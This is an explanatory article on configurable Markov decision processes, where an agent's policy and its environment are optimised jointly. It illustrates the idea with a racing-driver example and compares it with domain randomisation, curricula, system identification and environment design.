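# Configurable Markov Decision Processes: Optimising an Agent's Policy and Its Real Environment Together

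## What a configurable Markov decision process is

A configurable Markov decision process (Conf-MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions in which one can choose how an agent behaves and, within limits, how its environment responds. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning where an agent learns from reward by trial and error. The environment is fixed in an ordinary MDP, but in a Conf-MDP somebody can adjust it, much as a racing team adjusts a car, and the task is to find the behaviour and the adjustment that work best together.

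### The parts of an ordinary MDP

Metelli (2022), in *Configurable Environments in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the subject with a Formula 1 driver. The driver is the agent, and the environment is everything the driver has to deal with: the car, the road and the laws of physics. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed. An action a is something the driver can do in that state, such as braking or turning the wheel. The transition model P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that s' is the next state when the agent takes action a in state s. For example, it gives the probability that the car stays on the track when the driver brakes hard on a wet bend. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the car reached that state.

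After each action the agent receives a reward R(s,a), a number that is higher the better the action served the task. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. The initial distribution μ gives the probability of starting in each state. The agent's rule of conduct is its policy π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state. Put a policy into an environment and the result is an expected return, the average discounted sum of rewards:

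J(P, π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here the starting state comes from μ, the actions from π and each next state from P. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018), which introduced the Conf-MDP, keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

They also write the return in a second form, which makes it easier to see what a change of environment can achieve. For finitely many states and actions it reads

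J(P, π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) R(s,a)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s. The policy enters this expression twice, through the actions it prescribes and through d. The transition model enters only through d. A new set of tyres leaves the reward for a given action in a given state exactly as it was, and it pays off only if the car then spends more of its time in states where the driver collects more reward.

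### A set of environments in place of one

Solving an MDP means finding the policy that maximises J for the one transition model there is. Metelli and colleagues take that single model out and put a set in its place. Their Conf-MDP is the tuple

(S, A, R, γ, μ, 𝒫, Π)

in which S and A are the sets of states and actions, and R, γ and μ are as before. The configuration space 𝒫 is the set of transition models that can actually be brought about. The policy space Π is the set of policies the agent is able to carry out. A configuration is one setting of whatever can be changed, and it fixes one transition model P in 𝒫. When the agent and whoever sets the configuration (the configurator) share one reward function, the problem is cooperative, and solving it means finding the pair

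(P\*, π\*) ∈ arg max J(P, π), over all P in 𝒫 and π in Π.

The calculation thus outputs a transition model as well as a policy. (If the agent and the configurator have separate reward functions, a different definition of a solution is needed.) The same maximum can be found by first computing the return of the best policy in each configuration, then choosing the configuration where that return is highest. *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Analysis of Configurable MDPs* (Silva, Farina and colleagues, 2019) sets the problem up this way, defining the value of a "world" as the return of the optimal policy in it. A configuration therefore has to be judged by what the agent could do after adapting to it, which may be very different from what the agent does before adapting.

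The limits on 𝒫 are essential to the model. *Exploiting Environment Configurability in Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, 2020) shows that if the reward depends only on the state and every transition model is allowed, the best one moves the agent from any state directly to the most rewarding state and keeps it there, whatever the policy. In the racing example, the car would reach the finish line in one step from anywhere on the track. Real teams can change the wing and the tyres, but not the road or the laws of physics.

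### A driver, a car and four returns

The following illustration is invented, and its numbers come from no experiment. A driver can follow one of two policies, cautious or aggressive. The team can give the car one of two configurations, one for low speed and one for high speed. The four pairings have these expected returns:

| | Car set for low speed | Car set for high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious driver | 6 | 4 |
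| Aggressive driver | 3 | 9 |

The joint optimum is an aggressive driver in a high-speed car, with a return of 9. Suppose the team starts with a cautious driver in a low-speed car and tries to improve one side at a time. Changing only the driving lowers the return from 6 to 3, and changing only the car lowers it to 4, so the team rejects both changes and stays at 6. From the other two combinations, the result depends on which side changes first. For example, a cautious driver in a high-speed car has a return of 4. Changing the driving first raises the return to 9, but changing the car first raises it to 6, and it stays there.

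Small steps do not solve the problem either. Suppose the driver drives aggressively in a fraction x of races and the team independently fits the high-speed settings in a fraction y. The average return is then 6 − 3x − 2y + 8xy. Near the starting point, the product xy is negligible and both changes lower the return. Even if x and y stay equal as they rise, the average first falls to about 5.2, returns to 6 only when both fractions reach five eighths, and then climbs to 9. Metelli and colleagues concede a similar difficulty in their own algorithm. A method that guarantees improvement at every step may miss the best pair because reaching it can require passing through pairs with a lower return.

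The table greatly simplifies an MDP, but the same coupling appears in a small example that can be solved exactly. Silva and colleagues place a robot in a two-by-two grid, with a door between its cell and the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1. Walking round the door takes three moves, for a return of −2.71 at γ = 0.9. The configurable quantity is how far the door is open, which equals the probability that an attempt to go through it succeeds. From fully closed to about 0.3 open, the optimal return stays at −2.71 because the best policy is still to walk round, so someone who tested only a small opening, such as a tenth, would wrongly conclude that the door makes no difference. Beyond about 0.3, the best policy is to go through the door, and the optimal return rises to −1 when the door is fully open.

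The best configuration also depends on what the agent can do. If the driver cannot or will not drive aggressively, the aggressive row of the table no longer applies, and the best car is the low-speed one, with a return of 6. *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* (Metelli, Manneschi and Restelli, 2019) starts from this dependence, since agents with different policy spaces can behave optimally in different ways in the same environment. A configurator who misjudges the policy space Π may therefore build the wrong environment even if the arithmetic is correct.

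### What the model was for

Metelli and colleagues of the Politecnico di Milano presented the Conf-MDP at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. Silva, Melo and Veloso published a closely related formulation the same year, which penalises changes to the original environment. The Milan group was thinking of cases such as a teaching program that adapts the difficulty of its questions to a student, or a street network whose traffic lights can be retimed to shorten journeys. They argued that changing the environment may help the agent perform better and learn faster.

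The objective J measures only how well a policy and configuration perform together, not how long the agent took to reach them, so any faster learning is a by-product. Metelli's dissertation illustrates the difference with the racing driver. A team may look for the car that suits the driver best, which is a static aim, or it may give the driver a sequence of increasingly difficult cars so that the driver learns sooner, which is a dynamic aim. Metelli admits that the Conf-MDP does not yet capture the dynamic aim properly. Earlier work had pursued that aim, but by altering a simulator and leaving the real environment unchanged.

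An action can differ from state to state but a configuration can't, so "change the tyres" can't simply be added to the driver's list of actions. Metelli and colleagues have the configuration chosen once, at the start of an episode (one complete run of the task), and kept fixed throughout. Srivastava (2026), in *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a network that passes messages to their destination through airborne relays, where the designer wants both the best routing and the best relay positions. The routing decision should depend on where a message is, but the relays have to stay in one place for all messages. If the positions were part of the action, an unrestricted policy could pick a different position for every state, and the optimum would be a network nobody can build. One can prevent this by requiring policies to use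 the same positions in every state, but that amounts to treating the positions as a separate design variable.

*Learn to Change the World* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a borderline case, in which a robot must cross a fast river and can place stepping stones in it, though the current may wash a stone away. The robot moves under a fixed transition model during each episode and acts on the river between episodes. The transition model is the state of a higher-level MDP, in which the robot's actions are its changes to the river. Configuration is therefore a series of decisions with uncertain results, whereas in the 2018 definition it is a single choice that takes effect as intended.

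### Dynamics that vary without anyone choosing them

Researchers had dropped the assumption of one known, constant transition model long before 2018. In an MDP with imprecise probabilities, which goes back to work by Satia and Lave in 1973, one transition model is already in force, and the planner knows only that it belongs to a given set. A Conf-MDP also contains a set of transition models, but somebody chooses which one takes effect.

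Suppose a driver does not know which car the team has prepared and must settle on one style. The usual, robust choice is the maximin policy, the one with the best worst case. In the table, cautious driving guarantees a return of 4 and aggressive driving only 3, so the driver should be cautious. Satia and Lave also considered a maximax criterion, which is based on the most favourable model in the set. Under it, aggressive driving is best, with a return of 9. As Metelli's dissertation explains, maximax selects the best policy and the best transition model together, and the calculation is very close to the joint objective of a Conf-MDP. But for the uninformed driver, 9 is only an upper bound, because aggressive driving returns 3 if the car has the low-speed settings. The configurator can give the car the high-speed settings, and the driver should then expect a return of 9.

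In a non-stationary MDP the transition model changes over time, and again nobody chooses how. For example, as a track dries out during a race, the car behaves as in the low-speed column in the first hour and as in the high-speed column in the second. The driver does best by being cautious early and aggressive late. Adding time to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but still gives nobody control over how the track changes.

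The same environment can both change on its own and be configured. In a variant of Lu and colleagues' model, a road deteriorates at random from one episode to the next, which is non-stationarity in the traditional sense, and the agent can configure the environment by spending from a limited budget to repair the road.

The notation is not yet standard. Metelli's dissertation leaves 𝒫 and Π out of the tuple and includes two reward functions, one for the agent and one for the configurator, to cover conflicting aims. *Optimizing Empty Container Repositioning and Fleet Deployment via Configurable Semi-POMDPs* (2022) keeps all seven parts and describes the agent and configurator as two cooperating entities. *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2024) keeps only the states, actions, reward and discount factor. Srivastava minimises a cost, whereas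 the others maximise a return. The seven-part form is the most useful in practice because anyone using it must state both what can be changed and what the agent can do.

### The order of work

Anyone setting up or judging a Conf-MDP should first check that the real environment will change, not only a simulator of it. They then write down the actual 𝒫 and Π and settle who chooses the configuration. After that they can optimise, by calculation if the effect of each configuration is known and by learning from experience if it is not. If the configurator and the agent want different things, solution concepts from game theory replace the joint maximum. The objective should include the cost of changing the environment, and changes may be dangerous to make, which limits how fast one can proceed. The last step is to build the chosen configuration and measure whether it produces the expected gain.

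## Checking whether the real environment or only a simulator is being changed

Engineers often train an agent in a simulator whose settings they can change freely. Several well-known training methods rely on such changes but leave the environment where the agent will eventually work as it was. In a Conf-MDP, someone applies the chosen settings in the environment where the policy is used. For example, a racing team configures its car when it finds a good wing angle in a simulator and then fits the real wing at that angle. Varying the simulated angle so that the driver learns to handle any car doesn't configure the car, because the driver will race in whatever car is provided.

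In *Reinforcement Learning in Configurable Continuous Environments*, Metelli, Ghelfi and Restelli (2019) also distinguish changing an environment because one can and wants to use the changed version from changing it only to encourage learning in the original. A physical change can be of the second kind. A driving instructor who sets out cones in a car park changes a real environment, but the cones are a training aid because the learner will drive on ordinary roads.

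*A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides notation that makes the test more exact. It describes a collection of environments by a parameter, the context, which stays the same throughout an episode and determines the transition model. Researchers train a policy on one set of contexts and evaluate it on another. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, they usually train on 200 levels and test on the full range. The training method does not choose the test contexts. In a Conf-MDP, the configurator chooses the test context as well, so a reader can often classify a paper by checking whether the optimiser could choose the parameters of the environment where the final return was measured.

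### The objectives side by side

The approaches maximise different things. The right-hand column below applies each one to the invented example of the driver and car. Cautious driving earns 6 in the low-speed car and 4 in the high-speed car, while aggressive driving earns 3 in the low-speed car and 9 in the high-speed car.

| Approach | Objective | Choice and return |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | max over π of the average of J(P, π) over random P | Aggressive: 6 on average (cautious: 5) |
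| Robust control | max over π of the lowest J(P, π) over all P | Cautious: at least 4 (aggressive: 3) |
| Curriculum | max over π of J(P₀, π) for a fixed target P₀, after training on other P | Cautious: 6, if the target is the low-speed car |
| System identification | fit P̂ to real data, then max over π of J(P̂, π) | Cautious: 6, if the data show a low-speed car |
| Conf-MDP | max over both P and π of J(P, π) | Aggressive, in a high-speed car: 9 |

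Domain randomisation trains one policy across randomly varied simulator settings, and the probabilities chosen for those settings partly determine which policy results. If the two cars are equally likely, aggressive driving averages (3 + 9)/2 = 6 and cautious driving averages (6 + 4)/2 = 5. If the high-speed car instead appears with probability q, aggressive driving averages 3 + 6q and cautious driving averages 6 − 2q, so aggressive driving is better only when q exceeds 3/8.

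Robust control is the maximin rule described earlier, and it ignores the odds. (A driver who may choose a style at random before each race can do better than 4. Driving aggressively in a quarter of races gives an average of 5.25 in either car.)

A curriculum is a sequence of training environments chosen to speed up learning for a fixed target. The driver may practise in any number of easier cars, but only the return in the target car counts. System identification means adjusting a simulator until its behaviour matches measurements of the real system, such as an existing car. A Conf-MDP is instead used to decide which car to build.

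### When the real car stays as it was

Domain randomisation and joint optimisation both lead to aggressive driving in this example, but a team that confuses them can mispredict the result. Suppose the engineers let the optimiser vary the car along with the driving, get a predicted return of 9, and train the driver to follow the resulting policy. If the real car stays set for low speed, the driver earns only 3. Optimising the driving alone for that car would have led to cautious driving and a return of 6.

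Metelli and colleagues (2018) warn that a policy learned on one transition model may do badly when paired with another. They were arguing against optimising the policy and the model separately, but the warning applies even more strongly when the optimised model exists only in a simulator. Kirk and colleagues measure such a shortfall as the generalisation gap, the return in training minus the return in testing. Here the gap is 9 − 3 = 6.

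It is easy to mistake changing a simulator for changing the real environment because gravity, road friction and wing angle are all adjustable parameters in a simulator, while a workshop can change only the wing angle. The optimiser's output looks the same whether or not anyone can build the setting it found. Even a feasible setting may not be put in place, because the rules forbid it, the part arrives late or a technician restores the factory values.

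If the team is unsure whether the mechanics will fit the high-speed settings, it again averages over the two cases, with q now the probability that they will. The jointly optimised policy still has the higher expected return if q is above 3/8, but that expected return is less than 9.

A policy that takes the configuration as an input offers some protection if the real environment is left unchanged. Srivastava writes the policy as π(a|s, ζ), where ζ stands for the design parameters, because the best action depends on them. A driver trained this way would drive cautiously in a low-speed car and aggressively in a high-speed one, so the driver would still earn 6 if the high-speed settings were never applied to the real car. This works only if the driver receives the car's actual settings. If the driver received the planned settings instead, the driver would take every corner aggressively in a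 low-speed car and earn 3 again.

### Randomising the simulator

Roboticists took up domain randomisation because simulated experience is quick and safe to collect, while real experience is slow and can break the robot. The trainer sets a range for each uncertain parameter, draws a value from every range at the start of each episode, runs the episode and updates the policy. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the method to images, training an object detector on simulated pictures with random, deliberately unrealistic textures so that the real world might look like just another variation. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them amid clutter.

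Other groups soon randomised the physics as well. In 2018, Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation and obtained a policy that pushed objects on a real robot without further training, according to He and Xu's *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026). Tan and colleagues found the same year that randomising the physics alone was not enough for a four-legged robot. They had to improve the simulated motors first, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually follow this order, first calibrating the simulator against the physical system and then training for the highest average value over a range of simulators around the calibrated one.

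Many of these policies have a memory, which can raise their average score. A driver who remembers how the car handled on the first few bends can work out which car it is and adopt the right style. That driver would earn 6 in the low-speed car and 9 in the high-speed car, or 7.5 on average, minus whatever the driver loses on the first bends. A driver with one fixed style averages only 6. But even the driver with a memory falls short of 9, because half the races are in the low-speed car and no one reconfigures it.

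Some variants concentrate on bad cases. EPOpt (2017) optimises the average over only the worst outcomes in a set of simulators. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second agent to push the robot off balance. He and Xu conclude that such caution is worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares five ways of varying the simulator when training vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Varying the camera position and table height improved success on the real robot far more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, although all five together worked best. Changing the background or camera position every frame, instead of once per episode, raised real-world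 success by roughly 3 to 8 per cent. A real camera does not change position between frames, but this does not matter because the change is made only in the simulator and nobody intends to reproduce it in the real environment.

The camera example also shows that whether a parameter counts as a configuration depends on whether the engineers can set it. If a customer has already mounted the camera in an unknown position, it makes sense to train the policy over many positions. If the engineers can mount it themselves, they may do better to find the position from which the robot works best and fix the camera there. Treating an adjustable environment as fixed is a harder mistake to notice than failing to apply a chosen configuration to the real environment, because the policy still performs as promised and nobody sees the return that a better configuration could have added.

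*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomisation to language-model agents that call software tools. It uses noisy text in place of noisy sensors, temporary API failures in place of faulty motors, and irrelevant extra tools in place of visual clutter. The trainers add these disturbances because they expect agents to meet them in use, and they do not propose making the real APIs less reliable.

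He and Xu also describe attempts to have a language model choose the randomisation ranges. In DrEureka (2024), a model wrote both the reward and the ranges, matched pipelines designed by people, and produced a policy that let a four-legged robot balance on a yoga ball. He and Xu leave open whether this approach can be trusted where safety is at stake. The evidence on transfer in general is also limited, despite the number of demonstrations. They graded one claim from each of 185 papers and found that 145 isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 15 of the claims also reported a measure of spread. They found no independent replication that met their definition.

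### Fitting the simulator to the machine

System identification can be as simple as weighing a part and measuring its friction. Errors in the simulator's structure are harder to correct. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues corrected one by replacing the equations for a robot's motors with a neural network trained on real measurements. According to He and Xu, policies trained in the corrected simulator worked immediately on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and could get it back on its feet after a fall. ASAP, a 2025 method, runs a policy on a humanoid robot, learns a correction for the difference between real and simulated movements, and trains the policy further with the correction in place.

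SimOpt, from 2019, combines identification and randomisation. It compares real and simulated runs and shifts the randomisation ranges until the runs match. It needs no reward measured in the real world.

In all these cases, engineers use information from the machine to adjust the simulator. A successful configuration also ends with the simulator and the machine in agreement, but the engineers get there by changing the machine. If a paper reports only how closely the two matched, it is worth checking which one was changed, because a close match can result from either method, but only configuration changes the real environment.

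### Curricula that change the start or the odds

In 2018, the Milan group distinguished the Conf-MDP from two earlier methods for speeding up learning in a simulator.

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) considered tasks such as placing a ring on a peg, where the robot receives a reward only on success. A robot that starts far from the peg and moves at random almost never succeeds, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. Florensa and colleagues therefore started with the ring already on the peg, made short random movements to find nearby positions, and trained the robot to succeed from those. They kept only the starting positions from which the robot succeeded sometimes but not always, and began the next round of random movements from them. As the robot improved, the starting positions spread away from the peg.

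The method requires being able to start the robot in any state, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. It also assumes that the robot can get from the starting states to the goal and back. The method changes the initial distribution μ and leaves the transition model as it was. Florensa and colleagues still measured progress from the original starting positions, with little risk, because a policy that is optimal under one starting distribution is also optimal under another that covers the same states. The same is not guaranteed when the transition model changes, as the example of the driver and car shows.

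Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, did change the dynamics in training, and had to correct for it. Their method, off-environment reinforcement learning, is meant for rare events with severe consequences, such as a gust of wind that can crash a helicopter. An agent that trains under ordinary wind seldom sees such a gust. A simulator can produce it more often, but the agent would then learn for a world that is too windy. Ciosek and Whiteson multiply each run's contribution to the policy update by

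p(τ)/f(τ),

where τ is the sequence of states and actions in the run, p(τ) is its probability under the true conditions and f(τ) its probability under the altered ones. This technique, importance sampling, makes the average update the same as it would have been under the true conditions. A second optimisation adjusts the altered conditions to make the updates less noisy.

They tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In their version, a rare event with probability 0.01 shifted the landscape and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. On average over 48 runs, ordinary training barely reduced the overall penalty because it learned to handle only the normal episodes. OFFER learned to produce the rare event in about 80 per cent of training episodes and did far better. At that rate, weighting each rare episode by 0.01/0.8,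 or 0.0125, and each normal one by 0.99/0.2, or 4.95, restores the true proportions.

A configurator who could control the rare event in reality would reduce its probability to zero, but OFFER raises it to 0.8 because the agent learns from the event. When a paper's optimiser moves a parameter towards harm or difficulty, the resulting setting is almost certainly not meant for the real environment.

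*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) raises three objections to OFFER. The weights require a full transition model. They can also become unstable if the altered variable affects anything beyond the initial state. Finally, the conditions that give the least noisy updates may not be the ones from which the policy learns best. OFFER does not change the target, and none of these objections concerns it.

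### Environments designed to teach

OFFER adjusts the probabilities of known conditions, while unsupervised environment design automatically generates whole training environments, for example by deciding where to put the walls of a maze. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They noted that random placement seldom produces a proper maze, and that an adversary rewarded for the agent's failures soon walls off the goal, so the agent learns nothing.

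The PAIRED method trains three agents. An adversary builds environments, and both the protagonist, which is the agent being taught, and an antagonist attempt them. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. This difference estimates the protagonist's regret, which here means the return it lost by not playing the best policy in that environment. (In a Conf-MDP, regret over a whole learning process means the total return lost by not having used the best configuration from the start.) An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward because both agents fail. The adversary does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot yet solve, and these become harder as the protagonist improves.

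In the driver and car example, cautious driving has a regret of 0 in the low-speed car and 9 − 4 = 5 in the high-speed car, while aggressive driving has regrets of 3 and 0. Minimising the maximum regret therefore selects aggressive driving, whereas the worst-case rule selects cautious driving. If we add a third car that will not start and returns 0 for both styles, the worst case becomes 0 for both, and robust control cannot distinguish them. The maximum regrets stay at 5 and 3, so minimising maximum regret still selects aggressive driving. Dennis and colleagues prove a related result. If outcomes divide clearly enough into success and failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising the maximum regret selects such a policy. The guarantee applies to the exact minimum, which PAIRED only approximates.

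The configurator would ignore the broken car. In environment design, somebody else chooses the final environment, and the agent has to be ready for it. Dennis and colleagues separately mention work by Keren and colleagues on redesigning an MDP to maximise expected value, which is much closer to a Conf-MDP.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) extended environment design to tasks and environments together. Most random pairs of task and environment are impossible to solve. For example, the task may be to open a red door where there are no doors. The paper's system, ATLAS, keeps a store of pairs with high estimated regret, trains on them again and, in one version, edits them slightly to produce new ones. On a large random sample of problems, the versions with a store clearly outperformed domain randomisation, which solved almost none. Even a version that began with a single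 room, one object and a one-step task did well after repeated edits. The researchers also tested the agents on 150 problems they had designed by hand.

In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model was both the learner and the designer of its training environment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to guide several agents across a grid without colliding or falling into holes. A generator produced the training puzzles using three settings for each grid size: its share of the puzzles, the proportion of holes, and how often an agent must wait for another to pass. After each round of reinforcement learning on 4,000 puzzles, the model received a breakdown of its failures, a short history of earlier settings and an account of the training reward. It then proposed the generator's settings for the next round.

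The model trained only on two-agent puzzles. It then produced valid routes for 51.7 per cent of new three-agent puzzles, compared with 40.4 per cent after training with random settings and 14.8 per cent before any training. With five agents, the figures were 18.7, 15.1 and 1.4 per cent. The much larger Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 produced valid routes for 46.2 and 32.5 per cent of the three-agent puzzles. The partly trained model was also a better designer than the original, which suggests that learning the task helped it identify its own weaknesses.

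This is as similar to a Conf-MDP as a curriculum gets, since one learner chooses both its behaviour and its environment's parameters. But Chen and colleagues kept the validation puzzles the same from round to round, so improvement on them counts as learning. If they had scored the model on puzzles from its own generator, it could have raised its score most easily by removing the holes.

Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, generate a curriculum by working back from the hardest case. In their example, a fire engine must cross a burning forest of 16 tiles. An expert specifies the forest, and a genetic algorithm produces variants by, for instance, replacing a burning tile with road. Training on the resulting family improved learning, even where a single variant was not enough. Replacing the tile would count as configuring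 the real environment if a crew could put out that fire before the engine set off.

### Settings found in a simulator and then built

Most real configuration will involve a simulator, because few people can afford to build every candidate. An engineer placing the relays in Srivastava's network, for instance, would compare positions by calculation and install only the best. Such a project passes the test if the engineer then installs the relays. The simulator has to predict the effects of settings that nobody has tried, so a good match with the current environment is not enough.

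Searching over settings also makes simulator errors worse. Suppose ten settings all have a true return of 6, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount between −1 and 1. The setting that looks best will show a return of about 6.8 on average, and all of the apparent gain is error. The more settings the engineers try, the more the simulator will tend to overestimate the return of the one that looks best.

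It helps to sort the simulator's parameters into those that somebody will set and those that the agent will have to deal with. Suppose ω is the car's wing angle and ξ is the weather. The team should choose ω and π to maximise the average of J(P, π) over ξ, where P depends on both ω and ξ. This is a Conf-MDP objective with domain randomisation over the weather. If the team treated the weather as a parameter to choose, it would get an excellent car for a sunny day, even though it can't control the weather.

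*EnvOpt* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example from software. It changes the workspace in which a language-model agent works, such as a company's messages and documents, and leaves the agent unchanged. A second model, the research agent, observes the working agent attempting some tasks and edits a sandboxed copy of the workspace. It might turn emails into plain text, build a searchable catalogue of tables or write a guide to the available tools. It keeps an edit if the work costs less and the answers appear to be as good. It has no access to the correct answers to its practice tasks, so it cannot cut costs by writing them into the workspace. After each step the researchers check cost and accuracy on separate tasks with known answers, and stop when either gets worse.

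On AutomationBench, a set of office tasks, the edited workspace cut the cost of running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, by 72.7 per cent and raised its pass rate from 2.3 to 16.7 per cent. The same workspace cut the cost of the stronger Claude Opus 5 by 68.1 per cent and raised its pass rate by 1.3 points. For Claude Opus 4.8, the cost of 200 test tasks fell from $358 to $81. The search cost about $150, which the savings would cover after roughly 110 tasks.

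Li and colleagues rightly distinguish their work from environment changes made to improve training, because the agent keeps using the edited workspace. A digital workspace also avoids much of the usual gap between simulator and reality, because the files tested in the sandbox can be the files put into service. The work still differs from a Conf-MDP in two ways. The search optimises the environment for a given agent but not the agent itself, and some edits add tools, which changes the set of actions that the 2018 definition holds constant. The tests ran on benchmarks rather than in a working company, where messages keep arriving and the edited copy would have to be kept up to date.

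The main Conf-MDP experiments were simulated too. In 2018 the Milan group used an abstract model of a student and teacher and a simplified racetrack. In 2019 they used a two-state example, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and TORCS, an open-source racing simulator that stood in for a real car and in which they adjusted the front and rear wings and the brake balance. These count as Conf-MDP experiments because the researchers measured the return under the chosen configuration. The results can show that an algorithm finds good pairs of policy and configuration, but finding out whether a physical car would lap faster with those wing settings would require tests on hardware.

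## Stating what can be changed and what the agent can do

Once a team has decided to alter the real environment, it has to write down which environments it could actually produce. The usual way is to list the adjustable settings, collect them in a vector ω, give each one a range, and state how ω determines the transition model P_ω. For a racing team, the list might look like this (the ranges are invented):

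| Part of the environment | Can the team set it? | How to write it down |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics, track | No | The same in every P_ω |
| Weather | No | Random, with the same odds in every P_ω |
| Wing angle | Yes | Any value from 0° to 30° |
| Brake balance | Yes | 50 to 65 per cent of braking at the front |
| Tyres | Yes | Soft or hard, with nothing in between |

If Ω is the set of permitted combinations, the configuration space is 𝒫 = {P_ω : ω in Ω}. Ω may not contain every combination of values from the separate ranges, because the rules may forbid a steep wing on soft tyres, or the team may exclude combinations that are too dangerous to try.

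*Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* uses this form and also lets ω change the initial distribution μ, so the configurator can influence where episodes begin. The 2018 definition keeps μ fixed, so anyone who can change μ should say so.

### Free choice and mixtures of extremes

In 2018, Metelli and colleagues distinguished two kinds of configuration space. In an unconstrained space, the configurator can choose the next-state probabilities separately for every state and action. Their example is a teaching program that sets equations such as A + C = 3. The student assigns numbers to the letters and earns a reward of 1 each time they satisfy the equation. If the program can set any equation, it can earn the highest return by repeating one the student already satisfies, in which case the student learns nothing.

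The other kind of space starts from a few extreme transition models P₁, …, P_M, called vertex models, and allows only weighted averages of them:

P_ω = ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … + ω_M P_M, with no weight negative and all weights adding up to 1.

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the vertices. Two vertices give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. The same weights apply in every state, so the configurator cannot use one vertex on the straights and another in the bends.

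In the racetrack simulator, the state is the car's position on a grid and its speed in two directions. At each step the driver can raise or lower one of the speeds by one unit or leave both alone. The track is fixed, but the car's stability and engine boost can be changed. Stability is the probability that the car does what the driver chose; when an action fails, a random one replaces it. One stability setting makes the car more stable at high speed and the other at low speed. Engine boost improves performance but makes a breakdown, which ends the episode, more likely. Combining the two stability settings with boost or no boost gives four vertices. The search began with half the weight on each of the two vertices without boost. On one track, it ended with more weight on high-speed stability and an intermediate amount of boost.

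The car has only two features, but its four weights, which must add up to 1, have three degrees of freedom. If a real car had a stability dial set to x and a boost dial set to y, the four weights would be xy, x(1−y), (1−x)y and (1−x)(1−y). The convex hull also contains an equal mixture of "high-speed stability with boost" and "low-speed stability without boost", which no setting of the two dials can produce. A team with two dials should therefore optimise x and y, because the best set of four weights may describe a car it can't build.

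### Whether anyone can build a mixture

In an equal mixture of two transition models, the next state comes from each model with probability one half, with a new draw at every step. Some environments can work this way. For example, a teaching program can choose at random between an easy question and a hard one.

For a wing, however, a mixture of two settings can behave differently from the setting halfway between them. Suppose a car stops in 100 metres with a flat wing and in 60 metres with a steep one, and each stop counts as one step. In an equal mixture, half the stops take 100 metres and half take 60. A wing at the halfway angle might stop the car in about 80 metres every time, or in 70, since the airflow need not change in proportion to the angle. If the driver starts braking 90 metres before a corner, the car overshoots half the time under the mixture but never with the halfway wing.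 Here the mixture makes the intermediate setting look worse than it is, but in other cases it can make it look better.

In the racetrack simulator, mixing the two stability settings averages the probabilities that an action succeeds. If actions succeed 90 per cent of the time under one setting and 50 per cent under the other, an equal mixture gives 70 per cent. To test whether the mixture describes a real car, the team could set the stability dial halfway and measure how often actions succeed. If the measured rate is far from 70 per cent, the team should model the dial's effect directly instead of mixing the vertices.

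Metelli and colleagues give a small example in which mixing makes a large difference. The agent starts in state A and tries to reach B and then C, earning 1 if both steps succeed and nothing otherwise. One vertex makes the first step easy and the second hard, and the other does the reverse. With p = 0.1 and no discounting (γ = 1), the first step succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8ω and the second with probability 0.1 + 0.8ω, where ω is the weight on the second vertex.

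| ω | First step succeeds | Second step succeeds | Return from A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The two probabilities add up to 1, so their product is largest when they are equal. A team that can build only the two extremes gets 0.09. Alternating between the extremes from episode to episode doesn't help, because every episode still contains one hard step. To reach 0.25, the environment has to choose between the extremes at random with equal probability at each step, or have a halfway setting that actually gives both steps an even chance.

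The best ω depends on the starting state, whereas the best policy in an ordinary MDP normally does not. The best ω is 0.5 when starting from A and 1 when starting from B. If one episode in five starts at B and the rest at A, it is about 0.66. If more than four in nine start at B, it is 1. The configurator therefore needs to know the initial distribution μ before choosing ω.

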